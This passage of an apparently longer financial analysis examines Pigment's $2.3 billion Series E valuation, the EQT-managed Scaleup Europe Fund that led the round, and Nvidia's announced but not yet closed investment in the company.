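The longer record supports Pigment's account of its growth. If ARR doubled each year for three years to reach $100 million, it was about $12.5 million in early 2023, $25 million in early 2024 and $50 million in early 2025. Warnock's sources put ARR at roughly $10 million in May 2023, slightly below that path, and reaching $100 million from there in under three years requires ARR to more than double each year. The sources were anonymous, but their figure made Pigment look overpriced, so they probably weren't trying to flatter it.

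Pigment (2024) also reported that revenue had tripled in the year before the Series D. This is consistent with a doubling of ARR, because booked revenue lags behind subscriptions. A burst of sales late in one year shows up mostly in the next year's revenue. The tripling and the later doublings therefore shouldn't be plotted on the same chart.

Part of the growth has come from larger contracts. Sifted reported that ARR doubled in 2024 while the number of customers rose by 50%, so average ARR per customer rose by about a third. Large companies accounted for 57% of new revenue, according to Pigment's March 2026 release. Large customers tend to take longer to win and longer to leave, which makes revenue more durable but growth less even from quarter to quarter.

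### The forecast of another doubling

Crespo expects ARR to double again next year, according to 金融界, but the Chinese report doesn't give the starting figure. Doubling from $100 million would bring ARR to $200 million, and the $2.3 billion valuation would be 11.5 times ARR. Doubling from $155 million would bring ARR to $310 million, for a multiple of about 7.4. A buyer should ask for the forecast in dollars and the date it applies to.

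Each doubling requires adding a larger amount than the last. Pigment took more than six years to reach its first $100 million, and it would have to add another $100 million in one year to reach $200 million. A chief executive would be expected to forecast at least that much on the day of a funding announcement, so the forecast adds little to the evidence from past growth.

Net revenue retention would be a better guide. It compares what last year's customers pay now with what they paid then, counting upgrades, cuts and departures. If Pigment starts with $100 million in annual revenue and retains 120%, its existing customers will pay $120 million the next year, and new customers will need to add $80 million to reach $200 million. At 90%, new customers would have to add $110 million, over a third more, for the same growth.

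Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, matters more for software companies than it used to. Pigment pays for cloud computing and for the OpenAI models behind its conversational agents, and those bills probably rise as customers use the agents more. A price of 23 times ARR is about 29 times gross profit at an 80% gross margin and about 38 times at 60%, so two companies with the same ARR can be worth very different amounts.

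A fuller judgment of the valuation would require knowing how much cash Pigment has spent on growth. Pigment had raised $396.9 million before this round, so by the time it reached $100 million of ARR it had spent at most about $4 of its investors' money for each dollar of ARR. If half the money was still in the bank, it had spent about $2. A company that can add a dollar of ARR for one dollar of cash can keep growing for a long time on $250 million, while one that needs $4 would add only about $62 million of ARR before it had to raise money again.

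### What the French accounts could add

Some of this information may be available for free. Commercial companies in France must file accounts every year, according to *Comment déposer les comptes annuels* by the Greffe du tribunal de commerce de Paris. Motherbase's startup database entry, *Pigment*, gives the company number needed to look them up, 852785914. Stanciuc, EconoTimes and 金融界 don't cite any filed accounts in their reports on the round.

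Pigment's annual accounts should include booked revenue, profit or loss and year-end cash, which would be enough to check whether revenue has followed the ARR that the company describes. But companies file accounts only after the financial year has closed and shareholders have approved them, so the 2026 figures will come in 2027 at the earliest. The Paris company's accounts may also leave out part of the business. Sifted reported in March 2025 that 60% of ARR came from across the Atlantic, and if an American subsidiary signs those contracts, a reader would need accounts for the whole group.

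Until then, headcount gives a rough idea of costs. Motherbase estimates that Pigment has 534 employees. If each costs $150,000 a year including taxes and benefits, the payroll is about $80 million; at $200,000 each, it is about $107 million. Payroll alone could use up most or all of $100 million in revenue, before any spending on computing, offices or advertising. Pigment is probably still losing money, which is normal for a company growing this fast, but this estimate is too rough to determine how much.

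### The customers

Pigment's customers are well known. Besides those named at the start, Stanciuc lists the television company DirecTV and the data company Snowflake, and Sifted names ServiceNow, which sells software for running business processes. Pigment's 2024 release adds Datadog, which monitors computer systems, and the drugmaker Merck. It's a good list because large companies usually test software carefully before trusting it with their budgets.

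But the names don't indicate how much each customer pays. One department of a multinational may use Pigment for a single task, or the whole group may use it for all its planning. A company with several hundred customers also chooses which dozen to name in a press release.

Pigment's customers also include Anthropic and ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Crespo says that Pigment provides Anthropic's financial planning system, 金融界 reports. AI companies change their plans often and hire quickly, so they strain planning software more than a stable manufacturer would. They may also buy more of it as they grow. However, their spending depends on investors' enthusiasm for AI, as does Pigment's own valuation. If that enthusiasm fades, Pigment could lose sales just when raising money gets harder. Neither company is likely to be a large part of ARR yet, because even a $2 million contract, which would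 be big for planning software, is 2% of $100 million.

L'Oréal is the customer investors are most likely to misjudge, because they could easily mistake its 95,000 employees for users. L'Oréal can't be paying for all of them at anything like a normal price. At $100 a month each, it would pay $114 million a year, more than Pigment's entire ARR when it passed its milestone. If 500 people in finance and human resources did the planning, L'Oréal would pay $600,000 a year at the same price. Both the price and the 500 users are guesses, and L'Oréal may pay a fixed fee instead, but the contract is almost certainly closer to $600,000 than to $114 million.

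The contract may still be valuable, because pay is one of the largest costs at most companies and a customer that plans its payroll in Pigment has a reason to plan hiring and budgets there too. FrenchWeb similarly says that, to grow, Pigment has to get new customers up and running and then persuade them to use the software in more departments.

### What other software companies cost

Sigma, an American company that sells AI and data analysis software, is a useful comparison. It raised $80 million at a $3 billion valuation after its ARR passed $200 million, according to MarTech Series' *Sigma Raises $80 Million Series E, Doubles Valuation to $3 Billion*. That valuation is at most 15 times ARR. Sigma reported growth of more than 100% in its latest financial year, about the same as Pigment's.

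Pigment would need ARR of about $153 million to match Sigma's multiple, almost exactly what it would have in October if ARR had kept doubling annually since March. If that growth has held up, Pigment's investors paid about the same multiple as Sigma's. If ARR is still near $100 million, they paid about 50% more per dollar of ARR.

A single comparison is weak evidence, and Sigma's price is an imperfect benchmark. Investors paid $80 million for less than 3% of the company, and a few investors can agree on a high price more easily for a small stake than for a large one. The new investors included the venture arms of ServiceNow, Workday and the data company Databricks, which may have wanted a commercial partnership as well as a return.

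Listed companies provide a stricter test because thousands of people trade their shares every day. Warnock cites the venture capital firm Accel, which put the global average for subscription software at 5.7 times revenue in September 2022. That figure is four years old, and most of the companies behind it were surely growing more slowly than Pigment, so it is more useful as a rough guide to what investors might pay once Pigment's growth slows than as a measure of what Pigment is worth now. At that multiple, Pigment would need ARR of about $404 million to be worth $2.3 billion, or roughly two doublings from $100 million.

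Other planning software companies that have been taken over, such as Anaplan and OneStream, are closer to Pigment's business. A takeover price is solid evidence because the buyer has to pay it for the whole company. But it also includes a premium for control, which the Series E investors didn't get, and reflects the growth and interest rates of the time. Anyone comparing Pigment's multiple with those of these deals should compare the growth rates first.

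### Growth against cheaper software

The argument for the price is that a high multiple shrinks quickly if ARR grows quickly, as the table shows for two possible starting points.

| ARR in October 2026 | Yearly growth | ARR in October 2028 | $2.3 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $155 million | 100% | $620 million | 3.7 |
| $155 million | 50% | $349 million | 6.6 |
| $110 million | 50% | $248 million | 9.3 |
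| $110 million | 25% | $172 million | 13.4 |

In the top row, Pigment would be cheap by the standard of 2022. In the bottom row, investors would have paid more than twice that standard for a company with ordinary growth, and would probably have lost money.

Investors also want a profit, which requires more growth. To triple in value, Pigment would have to be worth $6.9 billion, or about $1.2 billion of ARR at 5.7 times revenue. Starting from $155 million, it would get there in about three years if ARR kept doubling every year and in about five if ARR grew by 50% a year. Further funding rounds would reduce each investor's share.

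AI could help Pigment grow that much. More than half of its new customers already come from older planning software, and an agent that rebuilds a company's models in days makes it easier for others to switch. Pigment could reach $1.2 billion by winning business from SAP, Oracle, IBM and Anaplan, even if the market for planning software didn't grow.

The case against the $2.3 billion price is that AI may make planning software less valuable. Business software companies often charge per user. If agents do the work of half the planners, a customer with 100 users may need only 50, and to keep the same revenue Pigment would have to double its price per user or earn the difference from AI credits. Part of the credit revenue would go to OpenAI, so a dollar of credits is likely to be worth less to shareholders than a dollar of subscriptions. Rivals can also use AI to write software, and customers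 with more products to choose from will push for lower prices. General AI agents might also replace some planning software.

AI could hurt Pigment's investors by lowering the company's revenue multiple as well as its sales. If AI made investors doubt that subscriptions will last, they might pay 3 times revenue for mature software companies instead of 5.7. Pigment would then need about $767 million of ARR to justify its $2.3 billion valuation, and $2.3 billion of ARR to triple its investors' money.

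AI will probably help Pigment more than hurt it over the next two years, because customers are leaving older products and Pigment has a working agent to offer them. Later, the same ease of switching could lead customers to leave Pigment.

On the public evidence, the valuation is defensible if ARR was around $150 million in October and still doubling, but hard to defend if ARR was close to $100 million. The new investors presumably knew which was true before they signed. For outsiders, the most useful number would be net revenue retention among customers who have been with Pigment for at least two years. Those customers have had time to try alternatives, and if they are paying more each year, AI has not yet made the product less valuable to them.

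## The Scaleup Europe Fund and its reasons for investing

EQT chose Pigment and presumably negotiated the price, but most of the money it invested almost certainly belongs to others. The headline on Stanciuc's report calls the lead investor an "EQT fund" and doesn't mention the European Commission. An August headline, on Dina's *'Still day zero'* (2026), overstated the EU's role when the same fund bought shares in Lovable, a Swedish company whose AI builds software for people who can't program. It announced that the EU had just become a shareholder. The EU supplied part of the money but had no vote on the purchase.

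### Whose money it is

The European Innovation Council (EIC) is the EU's programme for backing new technology, and the EIC Fund is its venture capital arm. The EIC's *About the EIC Fund* describes a fund under private law, with the Commission as a shareholder, that invests €0.5 million to €30 million in a company. The Scaleup Europe Fund invests €30 million to €300 million and can add far more later, according to EQT's *Scaleup Europe Fund*. Legally, the Scaleup Europe Fund is a compartment of the EIC Fund, which normally means a separate pool of money within a fund, with its own investors and manager.

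The EU's contribution comes from Horizon Europe, its research programme, according to the European Commission's *Scaleup Europe Fund to start making investments* (2026). The other founding investors are:

- Novo Holdings, which controls the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk
- EIFO, Denmark's state export and investment fund
- the German insurer Allianz
- the Dutch pension fund ABP, through its asset manager APG
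- Wallenberg Investments of Sweden
- CriteriaCaixa and Santander of Spain
- the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, with two Italian foundations

In December 2025 the European Innovation Council (2025) had also named BGK, a Polish state bank, as a potential founder, but BGK isn't on the August list.

The fund is aiming for €5 billion. ActuIA's *EQT appointed manager of the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026), citing Sifted, reported that about €2.5 billion had been committed by the end of 2025: €1 billion from the EIC Fund and €1.5 billion from the private founders. That money was probably not yet formally committed. In October 2025 the investors had only expressed their intention to set up the fund, according to the Commission release in The Quantum Insider's *European Commission Partners With Private Investors to Build Multi-billion Scaleup Europe Fund* (2025). Even after EQT was chosen in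 May 2026, the European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund* described the founders' formal commitments as still going through due diligence and board approval.

Some of those pledges have since become firm. *ABP commits €250m to EQT-run Scaleup Europe Fund* (Didymus, 2026) reported ABP's €250 million commitment on 5 October. ABP was already among the founders, so this is probably part of the €1.5 billion. Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, also joined the fund in October.

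When EQT won the mandate, it promised "a significant commitment of its own capital" but didn't give a sum. The size matters because a manager with €250 million at risk has a much stronger reason to be careful than one with €25 million. EQT didn't publish its fees either. Managers of private funds usually collect a yearly fee and a share of any profit, so EQT can earn money even if the fund's investments do badly.

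These figures allow a rough estimate of the EU's indirect stake in Pigment. If the fund invested the most of the six confirmed investors, it put in at least $42 million (a sixth of the round) and less than $250 million, for a stake of 1.8% to 10.9%. European Business Magazine's *EQT’s New Mission* gives €100 million as the fund's usual investment. That is about $112 million at the exchange rate FrenchWeb used for the round, and would buy 4.9% of Pigment. The EU's €1 billion is 40% of a €2.5 billion fund and 20% of a €5 billion one, so with an investment of the usual size, the EU would indirectly own between 1% and 2% of Pigment.

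### Who chose Pigment

EQT makes the fund's investment decisions independently and on market terms, according to the Commission's August release. Vestbee, a startup funding website, reports that the Commission and the other investors take part in the fund's governance but don't approve individual deals. Science|Business' *Swedish investment firm EQT has been appointed manager* quotes the EIC's work programme, which also leaves both the assessment and the decision to the manager. Christian Sinding, EQT's chief executive from 2019 to 2025, chairs the investment committee.

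If officials had picked Pigment, the $2.3 billion valuation might have reflected a wish for a French success. EQT made the choice independently, with its own money and reputation at stake, so the price is better evidence of what Pigment is worth. The evidence is still imperfect because EQT was under some pressure to invest quickly. Its new fund had a famous sponsor and a promise to close Europe's funding gap, and a manager in that position doesn't want to spend the first year turning down deals.

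### Six companies in four months

The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced the fund in her State of the Union address in September 2025. At the time, the Commission expected it to start investing by spring 2026, but the search for a manager began only in December. The EIC Fund's board chose EQT in May 2026. According to ActuIA, EQT beat the venture capital firm Atomico in a final round that three other bidders, Eurazeo, Northzone and Vitruvian Partners, did not reach.

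The Commission completed the legal steps on 4 August, and the next day EQT announced the first investment, in ICEYE, a Finnish company whose radar satellites can observe the ground at night and through cloud. EQT described ICEYE's financing as "recently announced", so the negotiations must have started before the fund legally existed.

The fund had made five more investments by early December. The details come from Lovable's *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), a post about Mistral by Lepke, Braun and colleagues at EQT, Dina's *Tandem Health lands $100m from the EU’s €5bn scale-up fund* (2026), and Tech.eu's *planqc raises Series B led by Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026).

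| Company | Announced (2026) | Business | Whole round | Fund's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICEYE | 5 August | Radar satellites | €450 million of new shares in a €1 billion financing, at over €10 billion | Co-lead |
| Lovable | 12 August | AI that builds software | $400 million at $13.3 billion | Co-lead with Menlo Ventures |
| Mistral | Probably August or September | AI models and computing | €3.0 billion at over €21 billion | Co-lead with Samsung |
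| Tandem Health | 15 September | AI assistant for clinics | $100 million | Lead |
| Pigment | 21 October | Business planning software | $250 million at $2.3 billion | Lead |
| planqc | 3 December | Quantum computers | Series B | Lead |

Lepke and colleagues call Mistral the fund's third investment. If they count in order of announcement, Mistral came after Lovable and before Tandem Health, and Pigment was fifth.

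These sums are for whole rounds, and the fund's own part is much smaller. The five rounds with a published size raised about €4.1 billion, counting only the new shares at ICEYE. If the fund kept to its usual maximum of €300 million per company, it supplied at most €1.2 billion of that. Investing that much would have used nearly half of the €2.5 billion in early pledges in 11 weeks, so the fund either invested well below its maximum or will soon need the rest of its €5 billion.

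For ICEYE, EQT also separated the new shares from the rest of the financing. Pigment hasn't published that split for its $250 million.

### The 82% figure

The fund's case starts from a finding by the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's lending institution. Lepke and colleagues cite the bank's finding that 82% of scale-up deals in the EU from 2013 to 2023 involved a foreign lead investor. They write that when European technology companies grow, the capital "and with it the ownership" has come from outside Europe.

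Their post doesn't define "foreign". If it means any investor from another country, then a Swedish firm that leads a round in Paris is foreign, and the Pigment deal would push the percentage up. If it means any investor from outside the EU, a London fund counts as foreign although it is European. Only a definition limited to investors from outside Europe would fully support the sentence about ownership. The bank's own report is the better source for this definition and for the size or age at which a company becomes a "scale-up".

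The figure also gives each deal equal weight, so a €20 million round counts as much as Mistral's €3 billion one. It is based on who led each round, which is a poor guide to who owns the company, because a lead investor might buy 5% and leave the founders in control.

Still, 82% is the kind of figure one would expect if Europe were short of large funds. According to ActuIA, the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, found that the EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital and the United States 52%. If lead investors were drawn at random from the world's venture money, about 95% of EU deals would have a lead from outside the EU. The lower figure of 82% suggests that European investors lead more often than their share of the money would predict. That supports the fund's diagnosis of a shortage of capital, which more money would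 address.

Pigment's history fits the statistic. The London firm Blossom Capital led its Series A, and American firms led the next four rounds. The Series E is therefore the first Pigment round with a lead investor from the EU. But Pigment is a poor example of the danger the statistic is meant to show, because after five foreign-led rounds it was still a Paris company run by both its founders.

The new investment changes Pigment's ownership only slightly. If the leaked $850 million valuation for the Series C was right and the Series D valued the company at $1 billion, the shares sold in those two rounds, both led by ICONIQ Growth, would now make up about a fifth of Pigment (ignoring any new shares for employees). The Scaleup Europe Fund's stake can be at most about half as large.

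### Does Pigment fit the mandate?

Pigment easily meets the fund's formal criteria. The fund invests in European technology companies from Series B until shortly before they go public, and Pigment is a Paris-based company at Series E. AI is one of the sectors the fund names. The round was also large enough for the fund to invest at least €30 million.

It is unclear whether Pigment counts as a deep tech company. The European Innovation Council said the fund would strengthen Europe's "most innovative deep tech scaleups", and the OECD says it targets strategic deep tech sectors such as semiconductors, robotics, energy and space. But the usual definitions of deep tech are loose. The Brussels Times' *EU selects EQT to manage €5b scaleup fund for deep tech growth* defines deep tech scale-ups as "companies developing advanced technologies", which could cover almost any good software company, including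 one that writes its own computing engine.

EQT's mandate page illustrates the problem with a first factory, a clinical programme and a new generation of chips, where a company needs a lot of money long before anyone knows whether it will succeed commercially. planqc fits that description because it is only now moving from development to series production. Pigment doesn't, because it had large customers and more than $100 million of ARR before the fund invested, and ordinary growth investors know how to value a business like that. Its conversational agents use OpenAI's models, so in AI Pigment is closer to a skilled user of advanced technology than a developer of it.

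Three of the first six companies the fund invested in sell applications: Pigment, Lovable and Tandem Health. The others are ICEYE (satellites), Mistral (AI models) and planqc (quantum computers). The investments in application companies are hard to explain if the fund's purpose is deep technology in the strict sense.

According to EQT, more than half of the companies in the fund will be early investments. The rest will be "Europe's scaled technology leaders", with established markets and a clearer path to returns, and EQT expects them to earn money while the early investments mature. This is reasonable for a fund with a pension fund among its investors, because a portfolio made up only of quantum computing and chip manufacturing could go ten years without a profit. Pigment almost certainly belongs to the second group.

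But this justifies Pigment as a source of profit for the fund and doesn't show that Pigment needed the fund. A taxpayer might still accept it if the profits from planning software pay for the riskier companies. Whether they do depends on how EQT splits the money between the two groups, and "more than half" refers to the number of companies, not the amount invested. Twenty early investments of €30 million each would cost €600 million, while ten leaders at €300 million each would cost €3 billion.

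### EQT's reasons for this deal

Shannee Braun, a managing director at EQT who works on the fund, explained the investment by telling the press that Crespo and Niccoli had "built a global category leader from Paris", Stanciuc reports. "Global category leader" matches the fund's aim of a good return, and "from Paris" matches its aim of a European base. EQT had also called ICEYE "a category leader" in August, so the phrase gives little information about Pigment in particular.

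EQT's case for Mistral, which Braun co-wrote, was much more specific. Lepke and colleagues argue that companies and governments increasingly want AI they can control, partly because of American export restrictions on the strongest models, and that Mistral can supply the models, engineers and computing power from Europe. This argument fits Pigment less well, because Pigment's agents run on OpenAI's models. If dependence on American AI is a growing risk for European customers, it is also a risk for a European software company like Pigment. Pigment could switch to Mistral, with which it now shares a major investor, but it would have to test every agent again.

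The fund more likely invested for ordinary reasons: Pigment is growing fast, more than half of its new customers come from older planning products, and four existing shareholders wanted to buy more shares. Sinding argues in *If You’re Building Something Extraordinary in Europe* that Europe has shown it can create good young companies but now has difficulty making them large. A company that needs to grow from $100 million of ARR to $1 billion is a natural candidate for the fund.

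EQT also offers its companies introductions to customers. This could help Pigment considerably, because EQT owns businesses in Europe, Asia and the Americas, all of which need budgets. Sales to companies that EQT controls would add revenue, but they would be weaker evidence that Pigment can beat its rivals in open competition, so any analysis of Pigment's future growth should check how much new ARR comes from them.

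According to the mandate page, EQT will bring global investors into the rounds it leads. World Innovation Lab, the only other new investor in Pigment's round, had also joined Lovable's round in August. EQT may have introduced World Innovation Lab to Pigment, but the fund looks for software companies on several continents and could have found Pigment on its own.

### The argument over public money

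Supporters of public money in growth funds point to Europe's shortage of growth capital. European Business Magazine cites Skype, which Microsoft bought, and Spotify, which listed in the United States, and argues that each deal made sense for the founders but moved future gains to American markets. On this view, a large European investor lets a company delay a sale or foreign listing until it is bigger. The fund also attracts other money. If the early figures are right, others contributed €1.5 billion alongside €1 billion from the EU.

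An old objection to state funds is that they may move slowly, favour politically attractive companies and earn poor returns. European Business Magazine presents the choice of a commercial manager as the answer, and for the most part it probably is. But a manager that selects companies on commercial merit will tend to pick those that private investors also like, and public money then replaces private money instead of adding to it. The EU's €1 billion also came from a research programme, so the fair comparison is with what laboratories or much younger companies would have done with it.

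The fund's private founding investors have less reason to worry about whether someone else would have invested, because they want a return either way. Novo Holdings' finance chief, Nigel Govett, told Science|Business that it was rare to have the chance to be a founding partner in something intended to transform Europe's ecosystem. ABP plans to put about €1 billion into European venture capital over three years, and its commitment to this fund is a quarter of that.

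ActuIA objects that no French institution is among the founders, even though France has steered more than €15 billion of institutional money into technology through its own scheme. It also raises the concern that decisions affecting French companies will now be made in Stockholm. French companies have done well so far, since two of the six in the portfolio, Mistral and Pigment, are from Paris, and the founders don't vote on deals. French savers would, however, miss out on any profits.

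Temasek's investment in the fund complicates the argument about ownership, because part of any profit on the fund's stake in Pigment will now go to Singapore. Temasek gains no direct say over Pigment, since the fund's investors don't choose its companies. Sharing the profit seems a fair exchange for more capital if the aim is to help companies grow, but less so if the aim is to keep the gains in Europe.

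The EU is also trying a fund of funds, which buys into private funds and lets their managers pick the companies. The Brussels Times' *EU nations and investors pledge €10b to boost tech scale-ups* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the EIB, seven member states and 14 institutions announced plans to direct more than €10 billion into scale-ups. The states are contributing around €2 billion of that to the fund of funds. Using many managers limits the losses from one firm's mistakes, but investors pay two layers of fees. The sums under discussion keep rising. Later that month, Tech.eu's *Europe's tech ecosystem demands decisive action on Ukraine* (2026) listed an EU proposal for a €50 billion equity fund, ten times the Scaleup Europe Fund's target.

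### Crespo's doubts about sovereignty

Before the funding round, Pigment's co-founder had criticized technological sovereignty, the idea that Europe should be able to rely on its own technology. In March 2025 Crespo told Sifted that she found it counter-productive and was "absolutely against the US and Europe rivalry". She said the United States was her largest market and most of her suppliers were American. She thought European companies would do better using the best technology available, wherever it came from.

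Nineteen months later, Crespo took money from a fund that exists largely because of worries about foreign capital. She may not have changed her mind, since in the same interview she supported several efforts to strengthen European technology, including a campaign for a single legal form for startups across the EU, and said they would help Europe take off. EQT backs similar reforms on its page. The fund has also shared the lead with an American firm at Lovable and with Samsung at Mistral, which is closer to Crespo's view than to a strict reading of sovereignty.

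Her position means the investment is unlikely to make Pigment's operations more European. Most of its ARR already came from across the Atlantic. If Pigment spends part of the new money on cloud computing and AI models, some of the Horizon Europe contribution will probably go to American suppliers.

### Would the round have happened anyway?

Pigment would very likely have raised money without the Scaleup Europe Fund, because its ARR was doubling and four American firms that already owned shares bought more. To show otherwise, Pigment or EQT would have to produce evidence that other investors had declined to lead the round or had offered much less than $250 million.

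Better terms are a more plausible benefit. Suppose two other investors had been willing to lead the round, one at a valuation of up to $2.3 billion and the other at up to $2 billion. Without the fund, the first would have won by bidding slightly more than $2 billion, and $250 million would have bought 12.5% of Pigment. If the fund was willing to go higher than both, it would have had to bid just above $2.3 billion, and the same money would have bought 10.9%. Existing shareholders would have kept an extra 1.6% of the company, worth about $37.5 million, without the fund paying more than it thought the shares were worth. The offers Pigment turned down, including the rights attached to the shares, would show whether something like this happened.

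If the fund had overpaid, Pigment's owners would also have got better terms, but at the expense of taxpayers and Dutch pensioners. EQT's promise to invest on market terms rules out overpaying in principle. The promise also limits how much difference the fund can make in any deal where other investors are ready to pay the market price.

Keeping the headquarters in Europe is the hardest benefit to judge. Pigment stayed in Paris under American lead investors, so another five years there would be weak evidence of the fund's influence unless the company had seriously considered leaving. A contract clause giving the fund a say over any move would be much stronger evidence. The clearest test will come when investors want to sell. Niccoli's previous company, Criteo, listed on Nasdaq. EQT will have a duty to get a good price for its own investors, and if an American software company offers the most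 for Pigment, a fund that decides on commercial grounds alone has good reason to accept. The fund also probably couldn't block the sale without special rights, because it holds less than 11% of the shares.

One company's results can't show whether the fund works, but a comparison group could help. Tech.eu's *EIC Scaling Club companies raise €4B, outpacing European deeptech peers* (2026) reports that companies in the club, another EIC scheme, went on to raise 128% of what they had raised before joining, against 56% for a control group. The gap is large, but if the club selected more promising companies than those in the control group, they would be expected to raise more even if the club did nothing for them.

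A good study of the Scaleup Europe Fund's effect would compare the companies EQT chose with those it nearly chose, and check after five years where each has its headquarters, how many people it employs in Europe and who owns it. Money raised would be the wrong measure, because the fund supplies some of it. EQT told Sifted in May that it had more than 100 companies in its pipeline, so there should be enough near misses to compare.

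## Nvidia's planned investment

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, named Pigment as one of the company's next investments on 13 October 2026, eight days before Pigment announced its round. In mid-November the investment was still a pledge of unknown size.

### The announcement in Paris

Huang was in Paris at the start of a European tour when he announced funding for four French companies. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments* lists them as Doctolib (digital healthcare), Genesis AI (robotics), Entalpic (new materials) and Pigment. President Macron met him the same day and welcomed the investments on social media, according to 凤凰网's *马克龙会见黄仁勋，英伟达将投资四家法国初创公司* (2026).

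Press reports disagree about how far the deals had progressed. BFM Bourse's *Nvidia investit dans quatre startups françaises, dont Doctolib et Pigment* describes Nvidia as concluding agreements to buy stakes, while Lecourrier.vn's *Le géant américain Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois start-up françaises d’IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia had announced its entry as a shareholder. Tech.eu's *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (2026) uses the future tense in its headline and the present tense just below it. On 21 October, Pigment still described the investment as planned. Because a startup benefits from calling Nvidia a shareholder, Pigment's wording is good evidence that the deal hadn't closed.

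Huang resigned in November, which raised doubts about whether Nvidia would keep his promises. Roxanne Varza of Station F, a startup campus in Paris, said in an interview published on 13 November that, to her knowledge, "none of that is being pulled off the table". EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s French investment pledges remain intact, Varza says* (2026) adds that she gave no amounts or payment dates. Varza said that two of the four companies were Station F startups and another was a partner, so she was well placed to hear of a withdrawal. However, Pigment may be the one without a link to her campus. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), which removed that reason for doubt.

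### What can change before the money arrives

An investor and a private company usually start with a term sheet, a short, mostly non-binding outline of the price and rights. The investor's lawyers and accountants then check the company's contracts and accounts. If they are satisfied, the two sides sign a binding agreement, often with conditions attached. At closing, the investor pays and the company issues the shares.

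Nobody has said whether Nvidia's planned investment in Pigment was still a term sheet in October or a signed agreement waiting to close. Nvidia could reduce its investment, ask for extra rights or withdraw before signing, but afterwards it could normally withdraw only if a condition was not met.

Nvidia's investment plans can change substantially, as they did with OpenAI. In September 2025 the two companies announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. In February 2026 Nvidia invested $30 billion, a figure given in Dina's *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week* (2026). FrenchWeb's *Jensen Huang en tournée en Europe* (2026) notes that Nvidia's 2025 announcement of more than 260,000 chips for South Korea also concerned future deployments, not chips already delivered.

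Nvidia's investment in Pigment will probably close. It is far smaller and simpler than the OpenAI deal, other investors have already agreed on a price, and Nvidia would embarrass itself by dropping a pledge that Macron had publicly welcomed. Outsiders may be able to check whether it has closed, because French companies have to register share capital increases. The filing would show when Pigment issued new shares, though it might not name the buyers.

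### How large the stake could be

Huang said in Paris that Nvidia would announce $2 billion of European investments within a week, on top of $8 billion over the previous year. Both figures come from Huang, and neither Dina nor Hürriyet Daily News lists the deals they include.

Some articles describe a $10 billion Nvidia plan. Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups as part of $10BN European investment* (2026) calls the total a pledge, and Le Monde Informatique's *Nvidia investit dans Doctolib et trois entreprises françaises de l'IA* calls it a strategy. The $10 billion is probably the sum of Huang's two figures, in which case Nvidia had already invested four-fifths of it before he arrived in Paris.

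Nvidia named 13 companies that week: the four in France, four in Germany and five from the London stop that *Jensen’s Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia* (Butcher, 2026) lists. An equal split of $2 billion would give each about $154 million. That can't be right for most of them, since four of the five from London had raised only about $190 million in total to date, by Butcher's figures. Either a few large deals make up most of the $2 billion or the total includes investments outside this list, so the average is a poor guide to Pigment's share.

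The funding round gives a better upper limit on Nvidia's investment. If the investment is part of the $250 million and the Scaleup Europe Fund invested more than anyone else, Nvidia's share is below $125 million, or 5.4% of the company. If it is in addition to the $250 million, the round sets no limit, although 凤凰网 describes all four French investments as minority stakes. The table uses $100 million as an example.

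| | Amount | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment's valuation | $2.3 billion | 4.3% |
| European deals Huang promised within a week | $2 billion | 5% |
| Nvidia's European investments over the previous year | $8 billion | 1.25% |
| Nvidia's equity holdings, July 2026 | $99 billion | 0.1% |
| Nvidia's market value, October 2026 | $5.7 trillion | 0.002% |

The last two amounts come from Dina. Readers can check the $99 billion in Nvidia's quarterly reports to American regulators, but a $100 million stake in Pigment would be too small to stand out there.

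Databases can make Nvidia's stake look much bigger than it is. Tech.eu's funding database lists Pigment at €223 million among Nvidia's investments, which is the whole round converted into euros. It lists Doctolib, Entalpic and Genesis AI at €0 each. Nvidia's actual contribution is unknown in all four cases. climateerinvest (2026), a blog that reposted a CNBC article on Nvidia's European deals in 2025, also gives total round sizes, such as €1.7 billion for Mistral, but clearly labels them as totals. Adding up the figures in such lists would greatly overstate what Nvidia has spent.

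### Does Nvidia pay for its own sales?

Critics object that Nvidia invests in companies that then use the money to buy its chips. Suppose it invests $100 million in a company that builds data centers, and the company spends $60 million of that on Nvidia chips. Nvidia books $60 million of revenue, which looks like strong demand even though the cash came from Nvidia. If the company fails to find customers, Nvidia loses both the value of its stake and a buyer.

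Some of Nvidia's European investments do resemble this. Nscale, which Nvidia backed in 2025, builds data centers and rents out computing power for AI. Mistral trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 Nvidia processors, Dina reports, and Nvidia is working with Mistral and others on a group of French data centers, including a planned 1.4-gigawatt site. Even in these cases, Nvidia can argue that the chips were worth buying if the customer's own clients pay enough for the computing, regardless of who provided the initial funding.

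Dina writes that Nvidia "owns much of its own demand", citing the growth of its equity holdings from about $7 billion to $99 billion in a year. Those holdings are a weak measure of the problem because they can rise without new spending when share prices go up, and they don't show how much of the invested money came back as orders. The better test would be the share of Nvidia's chip sales that goes to companies it has funded, and how much of those companies' spending their own revenue could cover.

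Pigment is a much weaker case of investment money returning to Nvidia through chip purchases. Most of its new money will go into research and engineers rather than chips. It also pays cloud companies to run Graphite, but budget calculations usually run on ordinary processors. The clearest route to Nvidia is through Pigment's agents, because Pigment pays OpenAI to use its models and OpenAI pays for data centers, whose operators buy chips.

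Nvidia would get back very roughly $2.5 million of a $100 million investment in Pigment, compared with $60 million from the data center company. This assumes that Pigment spends 10% of the investment on AI models, that the model supplier spends half of what it receives on computing, and that half of that computing spending ends up with Nvidia. These percentages are guesses, but even if Pigment spent three times as much on models, Nvidia would get back only $7.5 million.

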